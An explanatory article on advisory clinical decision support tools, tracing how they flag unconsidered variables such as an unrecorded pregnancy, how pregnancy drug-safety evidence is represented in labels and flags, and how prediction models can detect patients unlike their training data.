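# Clinical decision support that warns of unconsidered variables: how advisory tools work and whether clinicians act on them

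## What does it mean for clinicians to lead and AI to support?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician is deciding what to do. A familiar kind compares each drug order with the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. The first computerized systems date from the 1970s, and *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes them as slow, poorly connected to other systems and often limited to academic use. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of CDS, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The tools guard against harmful acts, such as ordering a drug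 to which the patient is allergic, and against omissions, such as failing to order clot prevention after a joint replacement.

"Clinicians lead, AI supports" describes an advisory design, in which the tool may inform or recommend, but the clinician decides and may ignore it. The nearest thing to an official statement of this idea comes from the World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' associations. WMA (2025) uses "augmented intelligence" for AI that supports human abilities without replacing them, and "physician-in-the-loop" for the principle that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care. The review requirement makes this stricter than a plain advisory design. However, the same statement allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently, as long as a human remains accountable.

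Suppose a woman is eight weeks pregnant, but her record does not mention it. Her doctor is about to prescribe a recently approved drug that has no human pregnancy data. A prediction model trained on patients who were not pregnant suggested the drug. The doctor has not considered the pregnancy, and the model has no basis for advice about pregnant patients. Whether a tool could warn of either problem depends first on the type of tool.

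### Rules, risk models and language models

The oldest kind of CDS consists of rules that people write by hand, in the form IF this, THEN that. A rule for the woman above might be: IF the order is for this drug AND the problem list contains "pregnancy", THEN show a warning. (The problem list is the part of the record that holds a patient's current and past conditions.) Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired, but if the pregnancy isn't on the problem list, the warning won't appear. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital tool with this problem. It prompted doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleens, which raises the risk of infection, but it relied on an entry on the problem list. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" somewhere, 71% had no such entry, so the prompt could not appear for them. The developers had to build a second tool to get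 the problem lists filled in.

Developers fit a statistical risk model to the records of past patients, and it then makes predictions from a fixed set of inputs, such as age, laboratory results and current drugs. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) gives an example of what those inputs can miss. One patient is getting worse and another is recovering, and at some moment their measurements are the same. A model that uses only the measurements from that moment gives both patients the same prediction, although the recovering patient is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care.

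Language models are the newest kind of advisory tool. They can process free-text notes, which rules and risk models usually cannot use, and *A roadmap for medical large language models* lists identifying missing or conflicting information among their uses. They are also less predictable. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that the established standards for judging prediction models assume defined inputs and outputs, whereas a language model's answer varies with the wording of the request, the surrounding context and the model's text-generation settings. Some doctors already use these models to look for what they have missed. One trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German general practice trainees, consults a language model to see "what haven't I thought of yet" but still makes the decision personally.

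Most of the research still concerns the oldest kind of tool, which follows rules or guidelines. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* counted 45 studies of these tools and 13 of tools that use AI or machine learning. In the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of physicians said they use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, but the most common uses were summarizing research and writing documentation, so the figure doesn't measure how many use AI for decision support. Definitions of AI also vary, and AHRQ's *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025) counts hand-written rules as a form of it.

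### How hard a tool can push

Any of these tools can deliver the same message with more or less force. The table shows this for the pregnant woman's prescription, assuming for now that the software has detected the pregnancy.

| Degree of force | What happens when the doctor orders the drug | Advisory? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference on request | Nothing, unless the doctor looks up the drug's pregnancy entry | Yes |
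| Passive notice | A line beside the order reads "no human pregnancy data", and the order goes through as usual | Yes |
| Interruptive alert | A window stops work until the doctor answers it; the doctor can dismiss it and prescribe | Yes |
| Hard stop | The system blocks the order, or releases it only if someone else agrees | No |
| Automatic action | The software cancels or changes the order by itself | No |

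This section defines a hard stop as Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) do in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*: the user either cannot take the action at all, or can proceed only if a third party overrides the block. That third party might be a pharmacist or a medical specialist, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes. A human still decides in that case, but the tool is no longer advisory because the prescriber cannot ignore it. Studies use the term loosely, so it is worth checking what each one means by it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on. If the prescriber can answer "continue anyway", the alert is interruptive but is not a hard stop as defined here.

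Whether an alert interrupts clinicians is separate from whether it requires them to respond. The primary care trial protocol *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol of an electronic health record* classifies alerts as active or passive, depending on whether they interrupt work, and as mandatory or optional, depending on whether the clinician must act or give a reason for declining. A pop-up that closes with one click is active and optional.

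Some designs strongly influence clinicians while leaving every choice open. *Application of Nudges to Design Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Trinkley, Maestas Duran and colleagues, 2025) applies a five-point scale of expected influence on behavior, with plain information at the weak end and pre-set defaults at the strong end. If the order screen opens with a pregnancy test already ticked, the doctor can untick it, so the design is still advisory, but the tick would probably influence the doctor more than a paragraph of warning text. The scores are a guide for designers, and Trinkley and colleagues did not measure them on alerts in use. Removing an option, by contrast, restricts what the doctor can choose. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies in which a hospital had removed a test or order from the ordering screen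 or list. The existing classification had no category for these studies, so the paper added one called "restriction of choice".

In the most automated systems, the software acts before the clinician does. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that a revision of the definitions kept all three categories. Before that revision, the autonomous category had three levels. At the highest, the AI starts treatment and the physician must take the initiative to contest it. At the lowest, the AI offers options and nothing happens until a physician acts, which would count as advisory in the sense used here even though it was labelled autonomous. Technical standards already allow for automatic action. *CDS Hook Response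 Profiles*, from HL7, the organization that sets standards for exchanging health data, provides for "cards", which a user reads and responds to, and "system actions", which HL7 contributors describe in a discussion of the standard as applying without user intervention. The use there is for insurance coverage information, not for treatment changes such as cancelling a prescription.

### An overlooked fact and a gap in the tool

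A flag can address two quite different failures, and the software that handles one does little for the other.

Sometimes the tool holds a fact that the clinician has overlooked. Suppose another clinic had recorded the woman's pregnancy and her doctor missed the entry. To catch this, the software needs the pregnancy recorded in a searchable form, a knowledge base that links pregnancy to the drug, and a trigger when the doctor orders it. Drug-allergy warnings work this way, and AHRQ's primer describes them as relatively straightforward to design. For a new drug, the knowledge base may contain little more than a note that there are no human data, but the software can at least display that note.

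At other times the gap is in the tool, because its developers did not build it to handle some feature of the patient, and it returns an answer anyway. A better list of drug facts would not help, because the problem is in the model that made the recommendation. The tool needs a way to detect records unlike its training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, and to withhold its answer, which is called abstention. This requires a description of the patients in the training data, a measure of how far the current patient differs from them, and a threshold beyond which the tool abstains.

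If the model takes pregnancy status as an input and its training data included no pregnant patients, a check of this kind could catch a record where the field reads "yes". In the example, though, the field is blank. The woman's age, blood pressure and laboratory results may look much like those of thousands of women in the training data, so the check may find nothing unusual. Her pregnancy is then an unmeasured variable, a fact that bears on the decision but is not among the inputs. Somebody has to ask her, test her or find the information in another source.

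Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in hospital discharge. An algorithm concludes that a patient who cannot walk on level ground may go home and have physical therapy there. That may be sound given the data in the record, but the patient lives in a walk-up building, with stairs at the entrance and more stairs to the bedroom. The record doesn't include the stairs, so analyzing it more carefully would not reveal them.

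The WMA recommends monitoring AI systems after deployment, especially outcomes in groups that the training data represent poorly. Such monitoring could show a hospital that its model performs badly for pregnant patients if someone eventually records the pregnancies, but it would come too late to help the first women affected.

### Counting right and wrong flags

An advisory tool can miss a real problem or flag one that isn't there, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In a hypothetical clinic, 1,000 women are about to receive the new drug, and 20 of them are pregnant. The tool flags possible pregnancy based on indirect signs in their records.

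Sensitivity is the share of pregnant women whom the tool flags. If it flags 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90%, and 2 women get no warning. The false-positive rate is the share of women who are not pregnant whom it flags by mistake. At 10%, that makes 98 of the other 980. The doctors therefore see 116 flags, of which 18 are correct. The share of flags that are correct, 18 out of 116 or about 16%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). In general,

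$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of patients who have the condition.

PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 200 of the 1,000 women were pregnant, the same tool would produce 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, and its PPV would be 69%. So a tool that performs well where many patients have the condition can become a nuisance in a general clinic, even with the same software. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would also raise the PPV in the original clinic, to about 64%, with about 10 false flags.

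An override is a decision to continue with an order despite an alert. A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are negligent. Suppose the doctors in the original clinic override 100 of the 116 alerts, a rate of 86%, and 97 of those overrides concern women who are not pregnant. The doctors are nearly always right, but 3 pregnant women still go home with the drug and no further discussion, in addition to the 2 whom the tool never flagged. Someone has to check which overrides were appropriate, because the rate alone doesn't show this. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* found that whether overrides are appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

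### Why leave the decision with the clinician?

The practical argument for clinicians leading is that they can get information the tool lacks. A doctor can ask a woman whether she might be pregnant, and a nurse can ask a discharged patient about stairs at home. An advisory tool leaves them the chance to ask, which they would lose if the tool acted by itself based on the record.

Responsibility is another reason for clinicians to lead. The WMA holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, though it wants developers and hospitals to share accountability. Saadeh and colleagues warn of "decision substitution", in which a product sold as decision support makes the decision in practice. If a recommendation rests on more factors than any clinician could assess in the time available, a clinician who accepts it has not really adopted it as their own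 judgment, and it becomes hard to say who answers for the result. Sokol and colleagues go further and call "decision support" a misnomer for most data-driven tools, because these tools give ready-made conclusions that compete with the doctor's own reasoning.

This objection is strong against the model in the example, which suggests a drug without giving the considerations for and against it, so a doctor in a hurry can do little more than accept or reject the suggestion. The objection is weaker against a flag reading "this model's training data included no pregnant patients", which gives the doctor something to reason with and leaves the conclusion open. In any case, the argument from responsibility shows only that someone should answer for the decision. Whether patients do better under an advisory design is a question of fact, and the answer depends on three assumptions.

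The design helps a patient only if the flag appears, the clinician attends to it, and the clinician judges it well, so the success rates of these three steps multiply. If a flag appears for 80% of the patients who need one, clinicians attend to half of those flags, and they respond correctly to 90% of the ones they attend to, then 36 of every 100 patients who need a flag benefit. Perfect judgment would raise that only to 40.

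The doctor may never see a warning for the woman in the example. If her record doesn't show the pregnancy, the rule does not fire, nothing prompts the model to abstain, and the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who is not pregnant. If a flag does appear, it is one of many. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* traces alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because so many are useless, to the volume of alerts and the number of false ones, and a PPV of 16% would reinforce that habit. Even a doctor who reads the flag carefully learns only that evidence is lacking, not whether the drug is harmful or safe, and leaving the woman's illness untreated may carry its own risks. The doctor has to weigh all this with the model's recommendation still on the screen, and people tend to follow a machine's advice even when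 it is wrong.

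## What can a tool say about a drug that has not been tested in pregnancy?

The drug in the example has no human pregnancy data, which is normal for a new drug. In 1977, after thalidomide and other medicines had caused birth defects, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised developers to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials. The exclusion of pregnant women spread worldwide and outlasted later US efforts to bring women into research (Falci, *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety*, 2026). Over the past decade, only 4% of trials worldwide allowed pregnant women to take part. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, found that 1.1% of the 4,616 trial applications it received from 2019 to 2023 included pregnant women (News Anyway, *MHRA launches Women's Health Programme*, 2026). Women who conceive during a trial often have to leave it (*Update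 on ICH Guidelines E21 & E22*).

Developers exclude pregnant women from trials to avoid harming a fetus, but women who take the drug after approval run the same risk, often with nobody recording the result. Falci cites an estimate that a trial of thalidomide with 200 participants would have harmed about 33 children and prevented about 8,000 cases of birth defects. Thalidomide's effect was so extremely large that a small trial would have revealed it. A trial of that size would probably miss a defect that a drug causes in one birth in a thousand, so researchers would still need to follow births after approval even if trials included pregnant women.

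The share of approved drugs that lack adequate pregnancy data depends on what counts as adequate. *Medication history-wide association studies for pharmacovigilance of pregnant patients* (Challa, Niu and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which 5% of the 213 drugs the FDA approved between 2003 and 2012 had any human data in the pregnancy section of the label. For 290 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, Falci puts the share of labels with human data on pregnancy and breastfeeding at under 20%. But a label can contain some human data without having enough to assess safety. *Post-approval Activities Providing Data on the Safety of Medication Use During Pregnancy*, a paper from the industry group TransCelerate, reports that fewer than 10% of medicines approved since 1980 have enough information to assess safety in pregnancy. A 2023 analysis of 422 new drugs, cited in *Clinical study design and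 modeling approaches to study secretion of drugs*, found that only 2% had a label statement supporting use in pregnancy or breastfeeding.

When a drug is approved, doctors usually have little evidence about its use in pregnancy beyond animal studies. Human evidence comes later, from registries that enroll pregnant women taking the drug and follow them through birth, health records, insurance claims, and reports of individual cases. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) issued final but legally nonbinding guidance on how companies should run such studies.

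Regulators are also trying to get pregnant women into trials. In May 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline called E21. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* says the guideline is meant to recommend when trials should include pregnant and breastfeeding people and when participants who become pregnant should be able to stay enrolled. Public consultation in the US and the EU ended in September 2025, and *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21* reports that the final version is not expected until early 2028. Even if companies follow it promptly, software will have little evidence about pregnancy to draw on for years.

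### Four states of evidence

"Not shown to be safe in pregnancy" can describe very different situations. A tool needs to keep at least four of them apart.

| State of the evidence | What researchers know | What a flag could read |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | The drug can damage a fetus, as the epilepsy drug valproate can | "Can cause birth defects. Review alternatives before prescribing." |
| Conflicting evidence | Some studies find a risk and others do not, as with the nausea drug ondansetron | "Studies disagree about a possible risk. See the size and quality of each." |
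| No adequate data | Nobody has studied enough human pregnancies to tell | "Risk unknown: no adequate human data." |
| Reassuring data | Studies of many pregnancies found no meaningful increase in harm | "No increase found in the pregnancies studied. See what size of risk they exclude." |

Valproate is a known teratogen, a substance that can cause abnormal fetal development. A new drug with no human data might be one too, or it might be harmless. If both produce the same red warning, a doctor may respond to the lack of data by stopping a treatment the woman needs, or may get used to dismissing the warning and miss it for valproate. Reassuring data rarely justify interrupting the doctor, but the doctor should be able to find them, since a frightened patient may otherwise give up a useful drug.

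The boundary between "no adequate data" and "reassuring data" depends on numbers. Suppose 300 women take a drug in early pregnancy and none of their babies has a particular defect. If the true risk of the defect is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* births is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest risk that the data leave reasonably plausible:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

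If none of 300 births exposed to a drug has a particular defect, the upper 95% confidence limit for the defect's rate is still about 1 in 100. For a defect that normally occurs in 1 birth in 1,000, that result is compatible with a tenfold increase. A flag reading "no birth defects reported" would be accurate but badly misleading, so the message should include the number of pregnancies.

### From letters to narrative labels

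US drug labels used to summarize all this with one of five letters, which AHRQ (2004) defines. Category A meant that the risk to the fetus was remote. Category B covered both drugs that had shown no risk in animals and had no controlled studies in women, and drugs that had shown a risk in animals but not in controlled studies of women. A drug never tested in a controlled study of women could therefore share a letter with one that had shown no risk in such studies. Category C meant that safety in humans had not been established, which could mean that there were no human data or only a few contradictory reports.

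Categories D and X both meant evidence of fetal risk. The benefits of a D drug might still justify using it, whereas the risks of an X drug clearly outweighed any benefit. The letters therefore mixed how much researchers knew with whether a doctor should prescribe the drug. Their order also suggested steadily rising danger, although an untested C drug could be safer than an untested B drug.

Researchers examined prescriptions from eight US health plans for 152,531 women who gave birth between 1996 and 2000. In the 270 days before delivery, nearly 40% of the women received a category C drug, about 5% a category D drug and about 5% a category X drug. When AHRQ announced the study, it added these figures together and warned that nearly half of the women who had received medicines might be taking drugs with no human evidence of safety or with evidence of harm. Most of those women were taking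 drugs of unknown risk. If a tool had raised the same alert for all three categories, about 40 of every 50 alerts would have been for category C drugs, and the 10 about known risks would have looked the same.

The study counted filled prescriptions, so it doesn't show which drugs the women took or whether any baby was harmed. After the first prenatal visit, only 1.1% of women received a category X drug. Much of the earlier exposure may have happened before anyone knew about the pregnancy, although category X also included fertility drugs, which women take to conceive.

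The FDA's Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule, which took effect in June 2015, added descriptive text to drug labels (*Points to Consider on the Use of Medicines in Pregnancy*). According to *A systematic review of pregnancy-related clinical intervention of drug regimens*, the text must cover the available human and animal studies, rates of birth defects and miscarriage, any dose changes, and the effects of leaving the disease untreated. This gives doctors far more information. But Falci reports that about a third of the drugs submitted between 2010 and 2015 missed the 2019 deadline for converting their labels to the new format.

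The narrative is also harder to turn into a rule. A programmer can write IF category = X THEN alert in one line, but a paragraph about a small registry, a worrying animal result and the danger of uncontrolled disease has no single value to test for. Someone has to read it, decide which of the four states applies, record the dose and stage of pregnancy it concerns, and repeat the work when the company updates the label. Experts may not agree on the answer. *Enabling pregnant women and their physicians to make informed medication decisions* (Davidson and Boland, 2020) describes an earlier project that interviewed specialists to produce rules for identifying substances that harm development. The specialists disagreed substantially about how to classify the rules.

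Labels also differ between regulators. The same systematic review found 139 US labels that recommended some clinical action in pregnancy, compared with 20 in the EU, so two tools built from official labels could give different advice about the same woman. Unsurprisingly, Challa and colleagues wrote in 2022 that practice still largely followed the FDA's letter categories, and their own spreadsheet for reviewing drugs had a field for the letter.

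### How a flag should change as births accumulate

An early report linked dolutegravir, an HIV drug, to neural tube defects, in which the brain or spine does not form properly. The apparent excess of these defects shrank as researchers counted more births, and the assessment of the drug changed. Doctors had to weigh the uncertain risk against the danger of untreated HIV, which threatens the mother and can pass to her baby.

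An invented example with round numbers shows what a good flag would do in such a case. Suppose a drug treats a serious illness, and a certain birth defect normally occurs in 1 in 1,000 births. The counts below are cumulative, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| When | Births after early exposure | What the flag should read |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | None | "No human pregnancy data. The untreated illness is dangerous to mother and baby. Compare with better-studied drugs." |
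| First report | 500, with 3 cases (0.5 expected) | "Unconfirmed signal: 0.6% of births affected, usual rate 0.1%. True rate could be 0.1% to 1.8%. Do not stop treatment without a replacement." |
| Larger study | 4,000, with 6 cases (4 expected) | "Signal has weakened: 0.15% affected, range 0.06% to 0.33%. A small increase remains possible. Stopping treatment still carries serious risks." |
| Long follow-up | 12,000, with 13 cases (12 expected) | "0.11% affected, close to the usual rate. Any increase is probably below 1 in 1,000. The untreated illness remains dangerous." |

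The first report is the hardest to handle. If researchers expect half a case for one harmless drug chosen in advance, the probability of seeing three or more by chance is about 1.4%. But if they watched 1,000 such drugs, about 14 would produce three or more cases by chance. The flag should therefore include the signal without presenting it as an established risk.

The right choice depends on the alternatives. If the first report is correct, the drug leads to 5 extra affected babies per 1,000 births. If an equally effective drug has reassuring data, switching makes sense even though the signal may be false. If the only alternative is no treatment, and the untreated illness seriously harms 50 pregnancies in 1,000, stopping the drug does more harm than continuing it, even if the signal is true. A flag that shows only the drug's risk pushes the doctor toward stopping in both cases.

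A flag also needs a date and somebody responsible for revising it. If a hospital wrote a strong warning after the first report and never updated it, the warning would still appear 12,000 births later. Trials have examined whether doctors change their prescriptions when they see pregnancy warnings.

### Mining health records for signals

Since registries are slow, researchers also search existing health records for drugs that seem to precede problems in babies. Challa and colleagues did this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They studied 48,434 pairs of mothers and babies whose records they could link in a database of 2.8 million patients. Software extracted the mothers' medicines and the babies' diagnoses from codes and free-text notes. For each of 1,054 drugs, they used a statistical model to compare how often each condition appeared in babies whose mothers were prescribed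 the drug during pregnancy and in babies whose mothers were not.

This came to 1,770,290 tests. The team analyzed only disorders of the nervous system in detail, for which it had 1,414 statistically significant signals. A pediatrician removed conditions that doctors could not detect in infants, such as dyslexia, and an obstetrician judged whether doctors would plausibly prescribe each drug in early pregnancy. The method found signals for 10 drugs that the team already regarded as teratogens, including valproate. It also pointed to five classes of drugs that the researchers thought deserved a new safety assessment: epilepsy drugs, psychiatric drugs, nausea drugs, opioid painkillers and cancer drugs.

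Finding known teratogens is some evidence that the method works, but only of its sensitivity. To estimate how often it raises false signals, Challa and colleagues would have needed a set of drugs known to be harmless in pregnancy, which they found hard to obtain. Without a false-positive rate, nobody can calculate the positive predictive value of these signals. It could be low, because 1.77 million tests at an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce about 88,500 significant results even if no drug had any effect. The team corrected for this but kept some results that failed the correction, relying on the clinicians' review to sort them.

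Chance is only part of the problem, because women who take a drug differ from women who don't, often in the illness that led them to take it (confounding by indication). A mother who takes an epilepsy drug usually has epilepsy, and her child may inherit a tendency to seizures whatever she takes. The usual remedy is to compare women with similar illnesses and backgrounds, but Challa and colleagues found that one hospital had too few linked records to do it. For epilepsy drugs, the reported odds of a disorder were 3% higher with exposure (odds ratio 1.03), and a modest difference between the groups of mothers could easily produce that. Fentanyl, an opioid, and naloxone, which blocks opioids, showed similar links to problems in newborns. Both drugs may cause harm, but the similarity may instead reflect the circumstances in which women receive them.

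The records can also be wrong about exposure. A prescription doesn't prove that a woman took the drug, and some drugs appeared in the records only because doctors didn't yet know about the pregnancy and so hadn't stopped them. The hospital's electronic pregnancy marker often switched on because a patient's body mass index had risen, so the researchers had to infer the dates of pregnancy from other codes. They also included only live births, so they could have missed a drug that mainly caused miscarriages.

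BOOST-HP, a project that the epidemiologist Almut Winterstein helps lead, builds more checks into its process. According to Falci, the team first mines data for links between medicines and outcomes, then judges whether each link is plausible, and finally evaluates which signals matter most clinically. The mining uses decision trees, so the researchers can see which variables produced a signal. Winterstein says she has seen less transparent AI models violate the basic requirement that exposure come before outcome. Such errors are easier to find in a transparent model, but its signals can still reflect the effect of an illness rather than the effect of its treatment. Davidson and Boland say that machine learning in general can at best suggest likely causes.

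Challa and colleagues say that their results are not guidance for prescribing. Such a signal should go to epidemiologists, who can check the charts and repeat the comparison in a larger set of records with properly matched mothers. If they confirm it, regulators can change the label and software companies can change the alert. If the signal went straight to the ordering screen, a doctor would have only a few minutes to decide what to do about an unverified suspicion, and the patient might act on it without medical advice. Falci cites a survey of more than 1,200 women in which 36.5% of those who stopped, reduced or skipped a medicine during pregnancy did so without advice from a clinician.

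## How can a tool detect a patient unlike those it was trained on?

Prediction models will have few pregnant patients in their training data for years, so a tool that uses one needs some way to recognize a patient it has no basis to judge. An ordinary model has no such check. A typical risk model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

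$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This formula gives a number between 0 and 1 for any total. A total of 0.5 gives a probability of 62%. If a data error makes the total ten times too large, the probability becomes 99.3%, so the corrupted record gets the more confident prediction. The probability depends on how far the patient is from the model's dividing line between the two outcomes, not on whether the training data contained anyone similar.

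In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether models that predict if intensive care patients will die in hospital become less certain when given extreme values. They picked an input at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 different inputs. Most of the models became more certain as the values became more extreme.

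Image classifiers have a similar problem. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model choosing from a fixed list of diagnoses has to pick one even when the tissue comes from a different part of the body. Missing data can make the problem worse, because many models fill blanks with the average value from the training data. A patient whose record is mostly blank can then look typical.

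### Range and eligibility checks

The simplest safeguard is a list of conditions that a record must meet before the model runs. A sepsis model for adults might require an age of at least 18 and a recent heart rate and blood pressure. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026) uses such a check to keep ordinary photographs out of a tool that reads brain MRI scans. The software averages the differences between an image's red, green and blue values and rejects the image if the result is 20 or more. MRI scans are gray, so their three values are nearly equal. CT and ultrasound images are also gray, so they pass this check and a later one has to catch them.

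An eligibility rule is usually better than a statistical detector for a gap that the developers know about. If the training data included no pregnant patients, they can write `IF pregnancy = yes THEN give no prediction`, and the rule will work even if everything else in the record looks normal. But rules cover only the exclusions that somebody thought of, and this one fails if the pregnancy field is blank. Simple range checks, which test one measurement at a time, miss values that are normal separately but unusual together.

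### Distance from the training data

A distance measure can catch strange combinations. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* is the list of the patient's measurements and *μ* is the list of their averages in the training data, so *x* − *μ* shows how far each measurement is from average. The *T* means this list of differences is written as a row instead of a column, so that the multiplication produces a single number. *Σ*, the covariance matrix, is a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, *Σ*⁻¹, makes a deviation count for less if the measurement normally varies a lot, and for more if it goes against the way the measurements usually vary together.

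Hemoglobin and hematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, normally rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, a patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on hemoglobin and two below on hematocrit has a distance of 8.9. A range check that allows three standard deviations would pass both patients, although the second record probably contains an error.

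For images, developers usually measure distance between the features that a neural network extracts, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Gupta and Monga calculate the distance from an image's features to the average features for each of four diagnoses, and reject the image if the smallest distance is above 80. They also reject it if the model's highest probability is below 80%, or if the probabilities are spread too evenly across the diagnoses.

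The choice of distance can greatly affect how well a detector works. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, trained a model to classify sarcomas, which are tumors of bone and soft tissue, from chemical marks on their DNA. They then tested whether several detectors could recognize brain tumors as unfamiliar. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

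The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.607. The average distance to the five most similar training samples scored 0.974, and the best method, which compares a sample's features with the main direction of each known tumor type, scored 0.975. The Mahalanobis distance probably did poorly because the covariance matrix for 500 features has 125,250 separate entries, and the team had 832 training samples from which to estimate them. The formula is the same as in the two-measurement example, but it needs far more data with 500 features.

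### Disagreement between models

Developers can also train several models for the same task and compare their predictions. They might start each neural network from different random settings or train each one on a different sample of the patients. If the training data include many people like the new patient, the predictions should be similar. If five models predict risks of 4%, 15%, 30%, 52% and 69%, the training data provide little basis for any prediction, and reporting only the average of 34% would hide this.

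But similar models can be wrong in the same way. If an absurd value pushes every model's prediction close to 100%, the models will agree. In the scaling test by Ulmer and colleagues, standard groups of neural networks became more certain, just as single networks did. One exception was a group whose training kept each network close to its own random starting point, but it was slightly worse at predicting deaths.

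Disagreement between models may be better at finding patients for whom a model performs badly, whatever the reason. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* tested this on GRACE, a score that doctors use to estimate risk in heart patients. The study built a second model from the same dataset and ranked patients in a separate dataset by how much the two models disagreed. For the 1% of patients with the most disagreement, GRACE was close to random guessing. For everyone else, it did about as well as in earlier studies.

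The researchers concluded that the 1% were poorly represented in the original data. They may be right, but the models could also disagree about a familiar kind of patient whose outcome is hard to predict. The difference may not matter to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the score, but it matters to a developer, because collecting more records will help much more if such patients were poorly represented than if their outcomes are hard to predict.

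### Conformal prediction

A distance of 80 or a 65-point gap between models doesn't by itself show whether a patient should be flagged, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Conformal prediction lets developers choose the rate of false flags instead, then sets the cut-off by counting how many held-out patients from the training population score above it.

Suppose the developers set aside 999 patients whom they did not use for training. These are the calibration patients. The software gives each of them a strangeness score, which could be a Mahalanobis distance or any other measure. When a new patient arrives, it calculates her score and counts how many calibration patients scored at least as high. If the answer is 12, then

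$$p = \frac{12+1}{999+1} = \frac{13}{1000} = 0.013$$

The added 1s count the new patient herself. If she comes from the same population as the calibration patients, she is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,000, so the chance of a p-value this low is 1.3%. At the 5% level, the tool flags any patient whose p-value is 0.05 or less, so it flags this woman and gives no prediction.

The same rule flags up to 5% of ordinary patients. If 400 of them come to the clinic, the tool will raise up to 20 false flags on average. Suppose the clinic also sees 8 patients who are unlike the training data, and the tool flags half of them. With 20 false flags, only 4 of the 24 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 17%. At the 1% level, the expected number of false flags would fall to at most 4, but the tool would no longer flag the woman with a p-value of 0.013.

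The mathematical guarantee covers only false flags. How many unfamiliar patients the tool catches depends on the strangeness score. If the score were the patient's house number, the tool would still flag no more than about 5% of ordinary patients, but it would also flag only about 5% of pregnant ones. The guarantee also holds only if ordinary patients at the clinic resemble the calibration patients. If the hospital buys a new laboratory machine that gives slightly different readings, the tool may start flagging far more than 5% of ordinary patients.

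Conformal prediction can also identify patients whose outcome is uncertain, which is a different problem from detecting patients unlike those in the training data. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a model that lists the outcomes it cannot rule out. If the list includes both survival and death, the software flags the patient for a clinician to review. A flagged patient may resemble many in the training data, some of whom lived and some of whom died.

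### Easy tests and hard tests

Reported accuracy for these detectors ranges from perfect to worse than guessing, depending mostly on what they have to detect.

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, tested software on an easy task, separating standard photographs of the retina from other images such as brain scans, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. Two very different methods achieved an AUROC of 1.000 on a collection of more than 60,000 images. The simpler one relied mainly on whether the image was round and smooth with dark corners. The researchers had trained both methods on examples of the images to reject, and the external test reused some kinds of outlier from the training, such as skin photographs and endoscopy images. The software is useful for catching a file uploaded by mistake, but these results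 are little evidence that it could detect an unusual patient whose retinal photograph looks normal.

Gupta and Monga report 99% accuracy for their combined checks, but they tested only 100 images. Their figures imply that 50 of these were invalid, and the software caught all 50. By the calculation used earlier for birth defects, it could still miss up to 6% of invalid images.

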